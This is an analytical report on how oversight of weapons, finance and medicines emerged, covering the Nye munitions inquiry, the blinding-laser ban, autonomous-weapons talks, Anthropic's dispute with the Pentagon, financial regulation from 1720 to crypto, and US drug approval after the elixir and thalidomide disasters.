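The US Senate's investigation of the munitions industry is the best place to look for evidence that firms were the main obstacle to controlling weapons. Gerald Nye, a Republican senator from North Dakota, led it from 1934 to 1936, when many Americans believed that arms makers and bankers had drawn the country into the First World War. His committee held 93 hearings and questioned more than 200 witnesses.

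The committee found that American arms companies had bribed foreign officials and sold to both sides in conflicts. Electric Boat, an American submarine builder, had divided up foreign markets with Vickers of Britain. Shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to work against limits on warships at the 1927 naval conference in Geneva. The committee also found that the War and Navy Departments had encouraged arms exports, because foreign orders kept open factories that the armed forces might later need.

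The committee did not show that any of this had caused a war, and it conceded in its report that munitions makers alone had not started one. Its best-known figures show that before the United States entered the war, Americans lent about $2.3 billion to Britain and its allies and $27 million to Germany. These loans gave bankers a stake in an Allied victory. But Britain's blockade had cut off most trade with Germany, and German submarines were sinking American ships, which gave President Wilson a reason to go to war regardless of what the bankers wanted.

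Four of the seven senators recommended that the government take over most arms production. Congress did not, but in 1935 it banned arms sales to countries at war and required a licence for every arms export. It lifted the ban in 1939 to help Britain and France, but kept the licences. The inquiry therefore provides good evidence that arms makers resist limits on their sales, and much weaker evidence that they cause wars.

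### Why the ban on blinding lasers succeeded

In the 1980s armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross brought together eye doctors, lawyers and weapons experts to study it. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a weapon at arms fairs, and the US Army had one close to production. That October, governments adopted a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. The protocol bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled its weapon at about the same time, and no army is known to have used such lasers widely since.

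Armies gave up little under the ban. They could keep the lasers they valued most, for measuring distances and guiding bombs, even if these sometimes blinded someone by accident. Commanders already had other ways to disable enemy soldiers, and feared that their own troops would be blinded. No large company depended on selling blinding lasers. The protocol has no inspectors, so it has probably succeeded more because armies had little interest in the weapon than because of enforcement. The ban shows that governments can forbid a weapon before it spreads, but they could easily do without this one.

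### Autonomous weapons: majorities without a treaty

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Some existed long before the current AI boom. Since the 1990s, Israel has exported the Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012. Accounts differ on how far these weapons have spread. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as already in use and spreading fast. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists know of attacks by autonomous drones in a few conflict zones, but armies have not adopted them widely.

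Most governments want new rules. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that 152 countries supported a UN General Assembly resolution in 2023 and 166 supported one in 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records a vote of 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. In October 2026, 163 countries supported a further resolution, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a binding treaty. But the resolutions are not binding. In 2023, the UN Secretary-General asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023).

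The best chance of meeting that deadline was a November 2026 review conference of the convention that produced the laser ban. Seven countries, without a great power leading them, proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to a binding agreement. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered these weapons. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel among the opponents. Since the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, any of them could block the proposal.

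Løvold (2026), who works for a group that wants a treaty, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the draft's wording changed on the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still had governments "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. An expert group will now work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and governments will then decide whether it should bind them.

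Governments agreed on the laser ban under the same consensus rule that campaigners blame for the failure to agree on autonomous weapons. The larger difference is that major armies expect autonomous weapons to help them win wars, and each fears that a rival will have them first.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In the United States, the AI company Anthropic tried to impose limits that the government had not accepted. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude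 and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance but dropped most of the others. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous killing and thought existing law had not anticipated surveillance by AI. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain or to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

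The courts have disagreed. In August a district judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She found that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but that its own lawyers had conceded Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic, which says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in business, asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November Morse thought the court would probably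 agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The government's supporters have a serious objection to letting a supplier of critical technology keep control over lawful military uses, as Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and Dahl raised the same difficulty about guardians whom nobody can dismiss. A contract term is also self-regulation, which the company can drop whenever it likes. But restricting the military to "lawful" uses is a weak limit where few laws cover the technology, and in Geneva the same administration was resisting new binding law on autonomous weapons.

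### States or firms?

The table gives the case record for each technology. Governments often make weapons themselves, so where there was no earlier sale, the first column gives the first use in war.

| Technology | First sale or use | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 1957 | 1940, for radioactivity; 1957, for a major reactor accident | Atomic Energy Commission, 1946 | The bomb, and scientists' lobbying | Duty to promote, 1954; split, 1975; Three Mile Island, 1979 |
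| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1940 | None; the IAEA inspects | Spread of nuclear technology | Wider inspections after Iraq; North Korea's exit |
| Chemical weapons | 1915 | 1899 | None; inspectors since 1997 | Iraq's attacks and the end of the Cold War | Destruction of stocks; violations by Syria |
| US arms exports | Before 1900 | By 1919 | Federal export licensing, 1935 | Nye hearings and fear of war | End of the embargo, 1939 |
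| Blinding lasers | Offered for sale by 1995 | 1986 | None; treaty ban agreed in 1995 | Red Cross campaign | No inspectors added |
| Autonomous weapons | 1990s | 2012 | None | Not applicable | Talks extended to 2028 |

Only civilian nuclear power and arms exports had a regulator that could stop them, and in both cases a national government was regulating companies. No international body in the table can stop a government. The warnings usually came early, so ignorance explains little of the delay. Governments delayed because they expected an advantage from the weapon, or feared what would happen if only a rival had it.

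Companies still influenced oversight. The chemical industry helped keep the United States out of the Geneva Protocol for decades, and reactor manufacturers obtained a limit on their liability. But the chemical industry had the Army's support when it succeeded in the 1920s, and Anthropic lost its government business when it opposed the Pentagon. The evidence on weapons fits an explanation based on rivalry between states better than the claim that commerce outruns governance.

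Even a treaty already in force may not last if the threat to its members changes. ThePrint reports that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because they fear Russia.

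## Finance: rules written after crashes

Governments also relax limits on banks and markets as the memory of the last crisis fades. Dagher (2018) studied ten booms and busts in *Regulatory Cycles*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund. In almost every case, the government loosened its rules or supervision while prices were rising and tightened them after the crash, a pattern called pro-cyclical regulation.

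### Ten booms and busts

Dagher started from a well-known list of the ten greatest bubbles by the economists Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber. He left out three cases, including the Dutch tulip mania of the 1630s, counted the American, Irish and Spanish housing bubbles of the 2000s as three cases, and added the English crash of 1825. The other six cases were the South Sea Bubble in England in 1720, the American crashes of 1929 and 2000, and the crises of the 1990s in Japan, Sweden and South Korea. For each case, he used historians' accounts to record how laws, enforcement and supervision changed before and after the crash.

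In the oldest case, Parliament made a rule before the crash, but it was one that an industry wanted. The Bubble Act of June 1720 forbade anyone to form a joint-stock company without Parliament's approval. The South Sea Company had pushed for the act because new companies were competing with it for investors. Many members of Parliament owned shares in the company, which had bribed some of them. After the crash, Parliament kept the act as a restriction on finance, and some historians think it slowed the industrial revolution. Parliament repealed it in June 1825, when many members had stakes in a new wave of companies, and the next crash came within months.

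Supervision often weakened along with the law. In 1984 Japan's finance ministry dissolved the division that regulated financial institutions, and its inspectors could visit each bank only once every two or three years. Irish regulators set broad principles and let the banks decide how to follow them. The US securities regulator's budget stopped growing in the late 1990s, as share prices soared. Dagher warns that budgets and staff numbers are rough measures of supervision, because agencies merge and many employees only process paperwork.

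In two of the cases, good supervision did not prevent a crisis. Sweden lifted old controls on its banks without letting supervision weaken, and Spain's central bank made lenders build up reserves during the boom. The reserves made the start of Spain's crisis less severe.

Dagher studied only booms that ended in crashes, so his sample cannot show how often governments loosen rules in a boom without causing a crash. He notes, for example, that economists generally approve of a 1994 law that let American banks open branches across state lines. The sample also leaves out any boom that a regulator calmed in time. The historians he relied on knew how each boom ended, so they had reason to look for ignored warnings and lax officials. His cases are good evidence that governments rarely tighten rules in a boom that is about to end in a crash, but weaker evidence that looser rules cause crashes.

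Politicians' desire to prove their competence could also produce this pattern, even without lobbying. *Regulatory Cycles* (Almasi, Dagher and Prato, 2022) presents a model in which voters cannot judge financial risk but competent politicians can. To prove their competence, these politicians loosen rules too far when risks are low and tighten them too far when risks are high. The model doesn't measure how much of the real cycle comes from this motive.

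### From the crash of 1929 to the SEC

Brokers had traded shares in New York since the 1790s, but the first law with much power over share sales came in 1911, when Kansas required sellers to get a state official's approval. Most other states passed laws of some kind over the next two decades. Sellers could avoid these laws by mailing their offers from another state. In 1913 a House of Representatives committee recommended national rules for stock exchanges, but Congress passed none for twenty years.

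During the 1920s, banks that could not legally deal in shares set up affiliates to do it for them. Dagher reports that their number grew from 10 in 1922 to 114 in 1931. Federal officials heard early complaints that the affiliates were illegal but took no action. A House committee later estimated that Americans had bought $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War and that half had proved worthless.

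Share prices fell by almost 90% between September 1929 and July 1932, but the crash alone did not lead Congress to pass a law. Then voters replaced the government, and early in 1933 a Senate inquiry led by a New York lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, questioned the country's leading bankers in public. Charles Mitchell, the head of National City Bank, admitted that he had avoided income tax by selling shares to his wife at a loss, and he resigned within days. His bank had also sold Peruvian bonds to the public without revealing its own staff's doubts about Peru.

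The Securities Act of May 1933 required companies to publish detailed information before selling securities to the public. The Federal Trade Commission could stop a sale if the information was false or incomplete. It could not reject a share for being a bad investment, as officials in Kansas could, so the national rule was weaker than approval before sale.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 extended regulation to trading and created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Richard Whitney, president of the New York Stock Exchange, led a large campaign against the bill and won some concessions. Brokers feared the Federal Trade Commission and preferred a new agency. Congress also let the exchanges keep writing and enforcing their own rules, although the SEC could change them.

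*FDR's lesson for AI regulation* (Gruver, 2026), by a retired Goldman Sachs partner, recommends a similar arrangement for AI, arguing that industry members know more than officials and that a government takeover would stifle competition. The original arrangement started badly. In 1938 Whitney went to prison for embezzlement. Two partners at the bank J.P. Morgan, one of them his brother, had known for months that he had taken money from a fund for the families of dead exchange members, and neither had told the authorities. The SEC used the scandal to make the exchange reorganise itself, and could do so only because it had power over the exchange.

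Later governments both weakened and strengthened the SEC's regime. In 1995 Congress overrode President Clinton's veto of a law that made it harder for investors to sue companies for fraud. Accounting firms and their trade body had wanted the law and had given about $17 million to political campaigns over the previous decade. In 2002, after the internet bubble burst and accounting scandals destroyed several large companies, Congress created a body to inspect auditors. Two years later the SEC let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed, in return for accepting supervision that they could leave at any time. It ended that programme during the 2008 crisis.

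### Brooksley Born and the derivatives market

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. For example, in a swap, a company that owes a varying rate of interest on $100 million might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5% and receive the varying rate in return. Two parties negotiate an "over-the-counter" derivative privately instead of trading it on an exchange.

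The modern swap market began with a 1981 deal between IBM and the World Bank. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates contracts on future prices, exempted most swaps from its rules. In 1994 Congress's auditors warned that the sudden failure of a large derivatives dealer could spread losses to other firms and to taxpayers. Procter & Gamble and Orange County in California both lost heavily that year, but Congress passed none of the bills that followed.

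On 7 May 1998 the CFTC's chair, Brooksley Born, published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a list of questions about whether the market needed more oversight. She asked about dealer registration, capital, reporting and clearing, in which a central body collects collateral from both sides and pays if one defaults. The document left every existing exemption in force.

The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and SEC chairman Arthur Levitt expressed "grave concerns". They had several reasons:

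- **Legal doubt.** American law generally made futures contracts unenforceable unless people traded them on an exchange. The SEC objected that Born's plan assumed that swaps were futures. If a court agreed, a party that was losing money might refuse to pay. The risk was greatest for swaps based on shares, which the CFTC had limited power to exempt.
- **Capable customers.** Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, argued that the parties were mostly sophisticated institutions that could protect themselves. Greenspan also thought dealers had good reason to check each other's finances.
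- **Expertise.** Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, said the CFTC existed mainly to oversee agricultural markets and knew less about finance than the other three agencies did. He also complained, according to InvestmentNews, that Born had ignored attempts at a compromise.
- **Competition.** Officials and bankers feared that dealers would move the business to London.

The legal objection was serious, because a regulator can cast doubt on a contract just by asking a question whose answer might make it void. But Congress could have removed the doubt by declaring existing swaps enforceable while still requiring dealers to report their trades and hold capital.

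The administration instead tried to stop the CFTC from acting. *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes a June 1998 White House email about a draft law to ban any CFTC rulemaking on the subject for more than two years. Born (1998) warned the House in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission* that the ban would apply even in an emergency.

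Within two months, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with more than $1 trillion of derivatives, nearly collapsed. In September the Federal Reserve persuaded 14 banks and brokers to rescue it with $3.6 billion. Born took the near-collapse as proof of her case, though her opponents could reply that private firms had paid for the rescue. In October Congress blocked new CFTC rules on swaps for six months, and Born left office in 1999.

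That November, Greenspan, Levitt and the new heads of the Treasury and the CFTC jointly recommended excluding most swaps between large parties from the CFTC's authority. Congress did so in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The act also kept the SEC from regulating most swaps in advance and overrode state gambling laws that might have voided them.

Banks and dealers had lobbied for the law, but the officials who overruled Born also had reasons of their own. Greenspan had long believed that markets discipline themselves, and the others had legal concerns as well. The officials' convictions and the industry's pressure both favored the same outcome, so this case cannot show which mattered more.

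### The crisis of 2008 and the Dodd-Frank Act

The face value of over-the-counter derivatives grew from $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in mid-2008. These figures are far larger than the sums at risk. In the $100 million swap above, for example, the parties exchange only the difference between two interest rates. The more dangerous growth was in credit default swaps, in which a seller promises to pay if a borrower defaults. Their face value rose from about $6 trillion in 2004 to $58 trillion in 2007.

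The insurance group AIG had sold such protection on almost $80 billion of securities, most of them backed partly by risky mortgages. An ordinary insurer would have had to hold reserves against those promises, but AIG did not. As the securities lost value, its customers demanded cash that it didn't have, and in September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to prevent a collapse. The government eventually committed about $182 billion, which it recovered with a profit.

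It's uncertain whether Born could have prevented this. Credit default swaps were a tiny market in 1998, and she had proposed questions rather than rules. AIG's federal supervisor also had the power to intervene but failed to see the danger in time. Most derivatives were interest-rate swaps, which caused few losses. Still, the bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers suggests she was asking the right questions. A London clearing house held collateral against $9 trillion of Lehman's interest-rate swaps and closed them out within weeks at no cost to its other members. Nobody held comparable protection against AIG. According to Dagher, Greenspan was among those who later saw the 2000 law as a factor in the crisis.

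Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. It gave the CFTC and SEC authority over swaps, required dealers to register and report their trades, and required most standard swaps to go through clearing houses. Born had asked about much the same subjects twelve years earlier.

The act also created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes rules for mortgages and other loans. The main problem before the crisis had been that regulators made too little use of the legal powers they had. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban unfair mortgage practices since 1994 but rarely did so until July 2008. When states passed their own laws against abusive lending, a federal bank regulator exempted national banks from them in 2004. The bureau's founders therefore wanted an agency whose only job was to protect borrowers, and they funded it through the Federal Reserve so that Congress could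 not limit its budget each year.

Writing rules after a crash also had drawbacks. Dodd-Frank was about 2,300 pages long, and by the end of 2015 regulators had finished only 267 of the 390 rules it required. Critics called it a costly overreaction. Cochrane's fear of badly designed rules applies to late regulation too, because legislators who act in a crisis have little time and face an angry public.

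Congress began loosening the rules while regulators were still writing them. In 2014 it repealed a limit on derivatives trading by insured banks, using text that came largely from Citigroup's lobbyists. In 2018, as Almasi and colleagues describe, it eased the rules for all but the largest banks. Silicon Valley Bank, which benefited from that change, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve, in its own review, blamed weaker rules and supervision as well as the bank's managers. In 2025 Congress cut the consumer bureau's maximum funding by almost half. The requirement to clear standard swaps is still in force.

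### Crypto-assets

Since 2009 people have traded crypto-assets, which are digital tokens such as Bitcoin that can be exchanged without a bank. The SEC warned investors about crypto frauds in 2013, and New York began to require licences for crypto businesses in 2015. National regulators claimed authority under older laws, but companies disputed it. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 with about $8 billion of customers' money missing, Congress did not pass a new law, and the SEC instead sued several of the largest crypto companies.

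The industry responded by spending heavily on elections. Fairshake and two allied political committees, funded mainly by the crypto firms Coinbase and Ripple and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million on the congressional races of 2024. Most of their adverts never mentioned crypto. They spent about $40 million of the total to defeat Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Brown lost, though he might have lost anyway, because Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points.

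In July 2025 Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers need a licence and must hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of tokens. The industry supported the law. Established banks also got a ban they wanted on issuers paying interest, because interest might have drawn deposits away from them.

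Most other crypto-assets still lack a law of their own. The House passed the Clarity Act in 2025 to divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC. A motion to open debate on it in the Senate needed 60 votes and failed 49 to 50 on 15 September 2026, according to *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback* (EconoTimes, 2026). Many Democrats wanted stronger ethics rules because of President Trump's crypto businesses, according to *New Clarity Act text lands before key Senate vote* (Crypto in America, 2026). In mid-November, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (Daodu, 2026) still treated its passage before January as an open question.

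The bill would give most of the authority to the CFTC. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes the critics' view that the industry wants the CFTC because it is much smaller than the SEC. Callander warned of this kind of shopping for a regulator. Industry executives deny it. They do have a reasonable argument for some kind of law, because the SEC's approach to crypto changed completely when Trump replaced Biden, and clear legislation would be harder for the next president to reverse.

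| Product | First sale | First credible warning | First body able to stop it | What prompted that body | What later changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US shares and bonds | 1790s | By 1911 | Kansas, 1911; national regulator, 1933 | Fraud in Kansas; nationally, the 1929 crash and Senate hearings | Limits on lawsuits, 1995; audit reform, 2002 |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | 1981 | 1994 | CFTC and SEC, 2010; CFTC's earlier powers disputed | Crisis of 2008 | Limit on banks repealed, 2014 |
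| Risky US mortgages | By the early 1990s | By 1994 | Federal Reserve, 1994 | Abusive lending to homeowners | State laws overridden, 2004; consumer bureau, 2010; funding cut, 2025 |
| Crypto-assets in the US | 2009 | By 2013 | New York, 2015; national powers disputed | Theft, fraud and money laundering | Stablecoin law, 2025; Clarity Act stalled, 2026 |

### Can a law the industry helped to write count as guardianship?

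A law that industry helped to draft can still create a guardianship structure, because that depends on who holds power once the law is in force. The chemical industry helped to write the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's inspectors are independent. The derivatives law of 2000 does not qualify because it took power away from regulators. The Clarity Act would formally qualify, but a small agency with too few inspectors for a large market might rarely use its authority.

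The GENIUS Act also meets the definition on paper, since officials can refuse a licence, inspect an issuer's reserves and order it to stop. It was early by the standards of finance, because no stablecoin failure had yet caused a general banking crisis. But it did not come before monetisation, since it followed the first major stablecoin by eleven years and came after the industry had spent heavily on an election. The independence of the oversight is also in doubt, because President Trump's family partly owns World Liberty Financial, the company behind a large stablecoin, and he appoints the heads of the federal agencies that enforce the law.

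## Medicines: how approval before sale came about

Congress was stricter with medicines than it had been with shares, and in 1938 it let federal officials keep dangerous medicines off the market. By then Americans had been buying medicines for well over a century, and for most of that time nobody had to test a new drug before selling it.

### A law about labels

Members of Congress introduced nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, according to *Part I* of the US Food and Drug Administration's history of itself. The one that passed, the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, dealt mainly with labels. It banned false or misleading labels and made companies declare on the label any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. A drug listed in the standard reference books had to match the strength and purity given there unless its label stated the difference. Officials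 could ask a court to seize goods that broke these rules.

The act did not require a medicine to be safe or to work. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the act's ban on false labels did not cover false claims to cure disease. Congress extended the ban to such claims the next year, but officials had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so the ban did not apply to a seller who believed in a useless remedy. The maker of Banbar, a weed extract for diabetics, was tried and acquitted. It took officials ten years and $75,000 to remove a claim to cure tuberculosis from the label of a product that began as a horse liniment.

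Vaccines and antitoxins were an exception. Their makers had needed a federal licence since 1902, when Congress acted after contaminated antitoxin killed 13 children in St Louis.

### Five years of deadlock

In 1933 Rexford Tugwell, an official in the new Roosevelt administration, had a small group draft a replacement for the 1906 act. David Cavers, a law professor and one of the drafters, later wrote in his history of the law, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, that the bill would have covered cosmetics and advertising, banned false claims of a cure even if the seller believed them, and let officials seize dangerous drugs. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced the bill that June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

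The bill had many opponents. Makers of patent medicines wanted to stop officials from seizing a product in several places at once. Publishers feared losing advertisements. Apple growers objected to limits on the lead and arsenic that their sprays left on fruit, and the Federal Trade Commission lobbied to keep its control of advertising. Cavers thought the companies' geographic spread made them especially strong, because every member of the House had some in his district. Callander also lists this advantage.

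The public heard little about this. In five years, Cavers found only one front-page report on the bill in the *New York Times*, about a disturbance in the Senate gallery. The FDA was not allowed to lobby, so it put together an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell. A journalist named it the "Chamber of Horrors".

Cavers puts part of the blame on the bill's drafters. He thought the first draft may have been too drastic, and that the drafters made enemies by not showing it to companies first. The companies didn't want to defeat the bill outright, since consumers might conclude that they had something to hide, so they tried to get a weak version passed instead.

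### Elixir Sulfanilamide

Sulfanilamide, one of the first drugs to work against bacterial infections, came as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company tested the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, and sent out 633 shipments. Medical journals had already reported that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys.

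The elixir killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the rest of it, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. They could seize it only because the label was false, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one had none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground to seize it.

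The FDA's *Part II* credits the public outcry with propelling the whole bill through Congress. Cavers gives the disaster a smaller role. He thought some law was always likely to pass, and his account shows that opponents kept fighting after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress left control of advertising with the Federal Trade Commission. In June the House approved a clause on court challenges that was written to please the apple growers. The agriculture secretary said the clause would practically nullify the law, and negotiators from the two chambers had to soften it before the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act could pass.

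The disaster did lead to the section on new drugs, which Copeland and a colleague in the House proposed only after the deaths. The drafters of the 1933 bill had been told to keep the FDA as a policing agency that acted after the event. Cavers believed Congress would never have accepted a licensing system, and he doubted the science was ready for one. The earlier bills would have given officials a better reason to seize the elixir, but Cavers thought the deaths might have happened anyway.

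Under the new section, a company had to send the FDA its safety tests, along with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA then had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180. If it did nothing, the company could start selling.

In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) describe "tragedy" as the main rival to capture in explaining where regulation comes from. The elixir deaths fit that explanation, but they mattered so much partly because Congress already had a bill that had sponsors and had been debated for five years.

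### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. At first, West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and by 1960 they were taking a million doses a day.

That September the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier. As a student in 1937, she had helped identify the poison in the elixir. In a memoir published by the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would make an easy first assignment.

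Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found problems in every part of the application. Many of the doctors' reports read more like testimonials than studies. They told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which stopped it from taking effect after 60 days. In February 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug, and she asked for proof that it was safe for a foetus. According to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*, a Merrell executive repeatedly called, wrote and visited, and complained to her superior that one of her letters was "somewhat libelous", but her superior backed her.

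She had turned Merrell down four times by November 1961, when Grünenthal withdrew the drug after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* reports that the drug harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany, which had no effective drug law, and at least 10,000 worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States.

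West Germany had about 55 million people and the United States about 180 million. At the West German rate, thalidomide would have harmed about 16,000 American children, close to the estimate that a British campaign group gave The Independent. This figure is probably too high, because Germans took the drug for four years, while Merrell would have sold it for about one year before the withdrawal. Even a tenth of the German rate would have meant 1,600 children, almost a hundred times the official American count.

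The official count may be too low, because the 1938 act barely regulated drugs that companies gave away for testing. Merrell had supplied thalidomide to more than 1,200 doctors in what it called trials. About 20,000 patients took it, including at least 207 pregnant women, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. When Grünenthal withdrew the drug, Merrell wrote to only 37 of the American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book on the case, found about 100 American survivors, though many can't prove what their mothers took.

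Luck also played a part. A less careful reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she first turned the drug down. The delay protected Americans because mass use in other countries revealed the harm first, an example of what Gans calls learning by doing.

Even so, this is the best evidence in these histories that a regulator already in place prevents harm. Two rich countries dealt with the same drug in the same years, and the one whose regulator could demand evidence had a small fraction of the other's injuries.

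### The amendments of 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices since 1959 but could not get a bill passed. His staff learned about Kelsey's dealings with Merrell and leaked the story to the *Washington Post*, which put her on its front page in July 1962. That October, a disaster once again led Congress to pass a bill that reformers had written for other reasons. As *Orphans in the Market* explains, Kefauver's bill had by then lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition.

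The amendments closed the gap that had worried Kelsey every 60 days by making companies wait for the FDA's approval before selling a drug. Companies also had to show that the drug worked, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. Before testing a drug on people, they had to send the FDA their plans, and participants had to give informed consent.

The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* objects that most of this concerned whether drugs worked, when thalidomide's problem was safety, which the FDA already had the power to judge. That's largely right, although the controls on trials did address how most of the known American victims were exposed. A law passed in alarm can also keep the wrong test in place for decades. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* criticises the reliance on animal tests, since thalidomide doesn't cause birth defects when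 given to pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals.

### How approval works today

An ordinary new drug now goes through these steps:

1. **Laboratory and animal tests.** The company studies what the drug does to cells and usually to animals, and looks for a dose that should be safe to try in people.
2. **Permission to begin trials.** The company sends the FDA its results and its plan for the first trial. It can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but an ethics board must also agree.
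3. **Phase 1.** Researchers give the drug to between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to learn how the body handles it and which doses people tolerate.
4. **Phase 2.** Up to several hundred patients take the drug, which gives the first good indication of whether it works.
5. **Phase 3.** Several hundred to a few thousand patients take part. Researchers usually assign them at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results.
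6. **Review.** FDA staff check the data, inspect factories and trial sites, and negotiate the label. The review usually takes between six months and a year, and the FDA can approve the drug, refuse it or ask for more evidence.
7. **Monitoring.** The company must report serious side effects after the drug goes on sale. The FDA can require further studies, change the label or withdraw its approval.

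Monitoring matters because even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case.

Companies would not produce most of this evidence if approval did not require it. Merrell offered testimonials because it expected them to be enough. After 1962 the FDA reviewed drugs it had cleared for safety alone and judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective. Their makers had been selling them for years and either had not found this out or had not said so. Requiring approval before sale gives firms a reason to investigate, which they often lack in Figueroa and colleagues' model. Advocates of an "FDA for AI" mostly want to copy this feature.

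Requiring approval before sale also imposes a heavy burden. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, and Kelsey recalled that later applications ran to 150 to 200 volumes, each about as thick as a city telephone directory. Economists disagree about how many useful drugs the 1962 rules kept off the market.

### Reputation as a source of power

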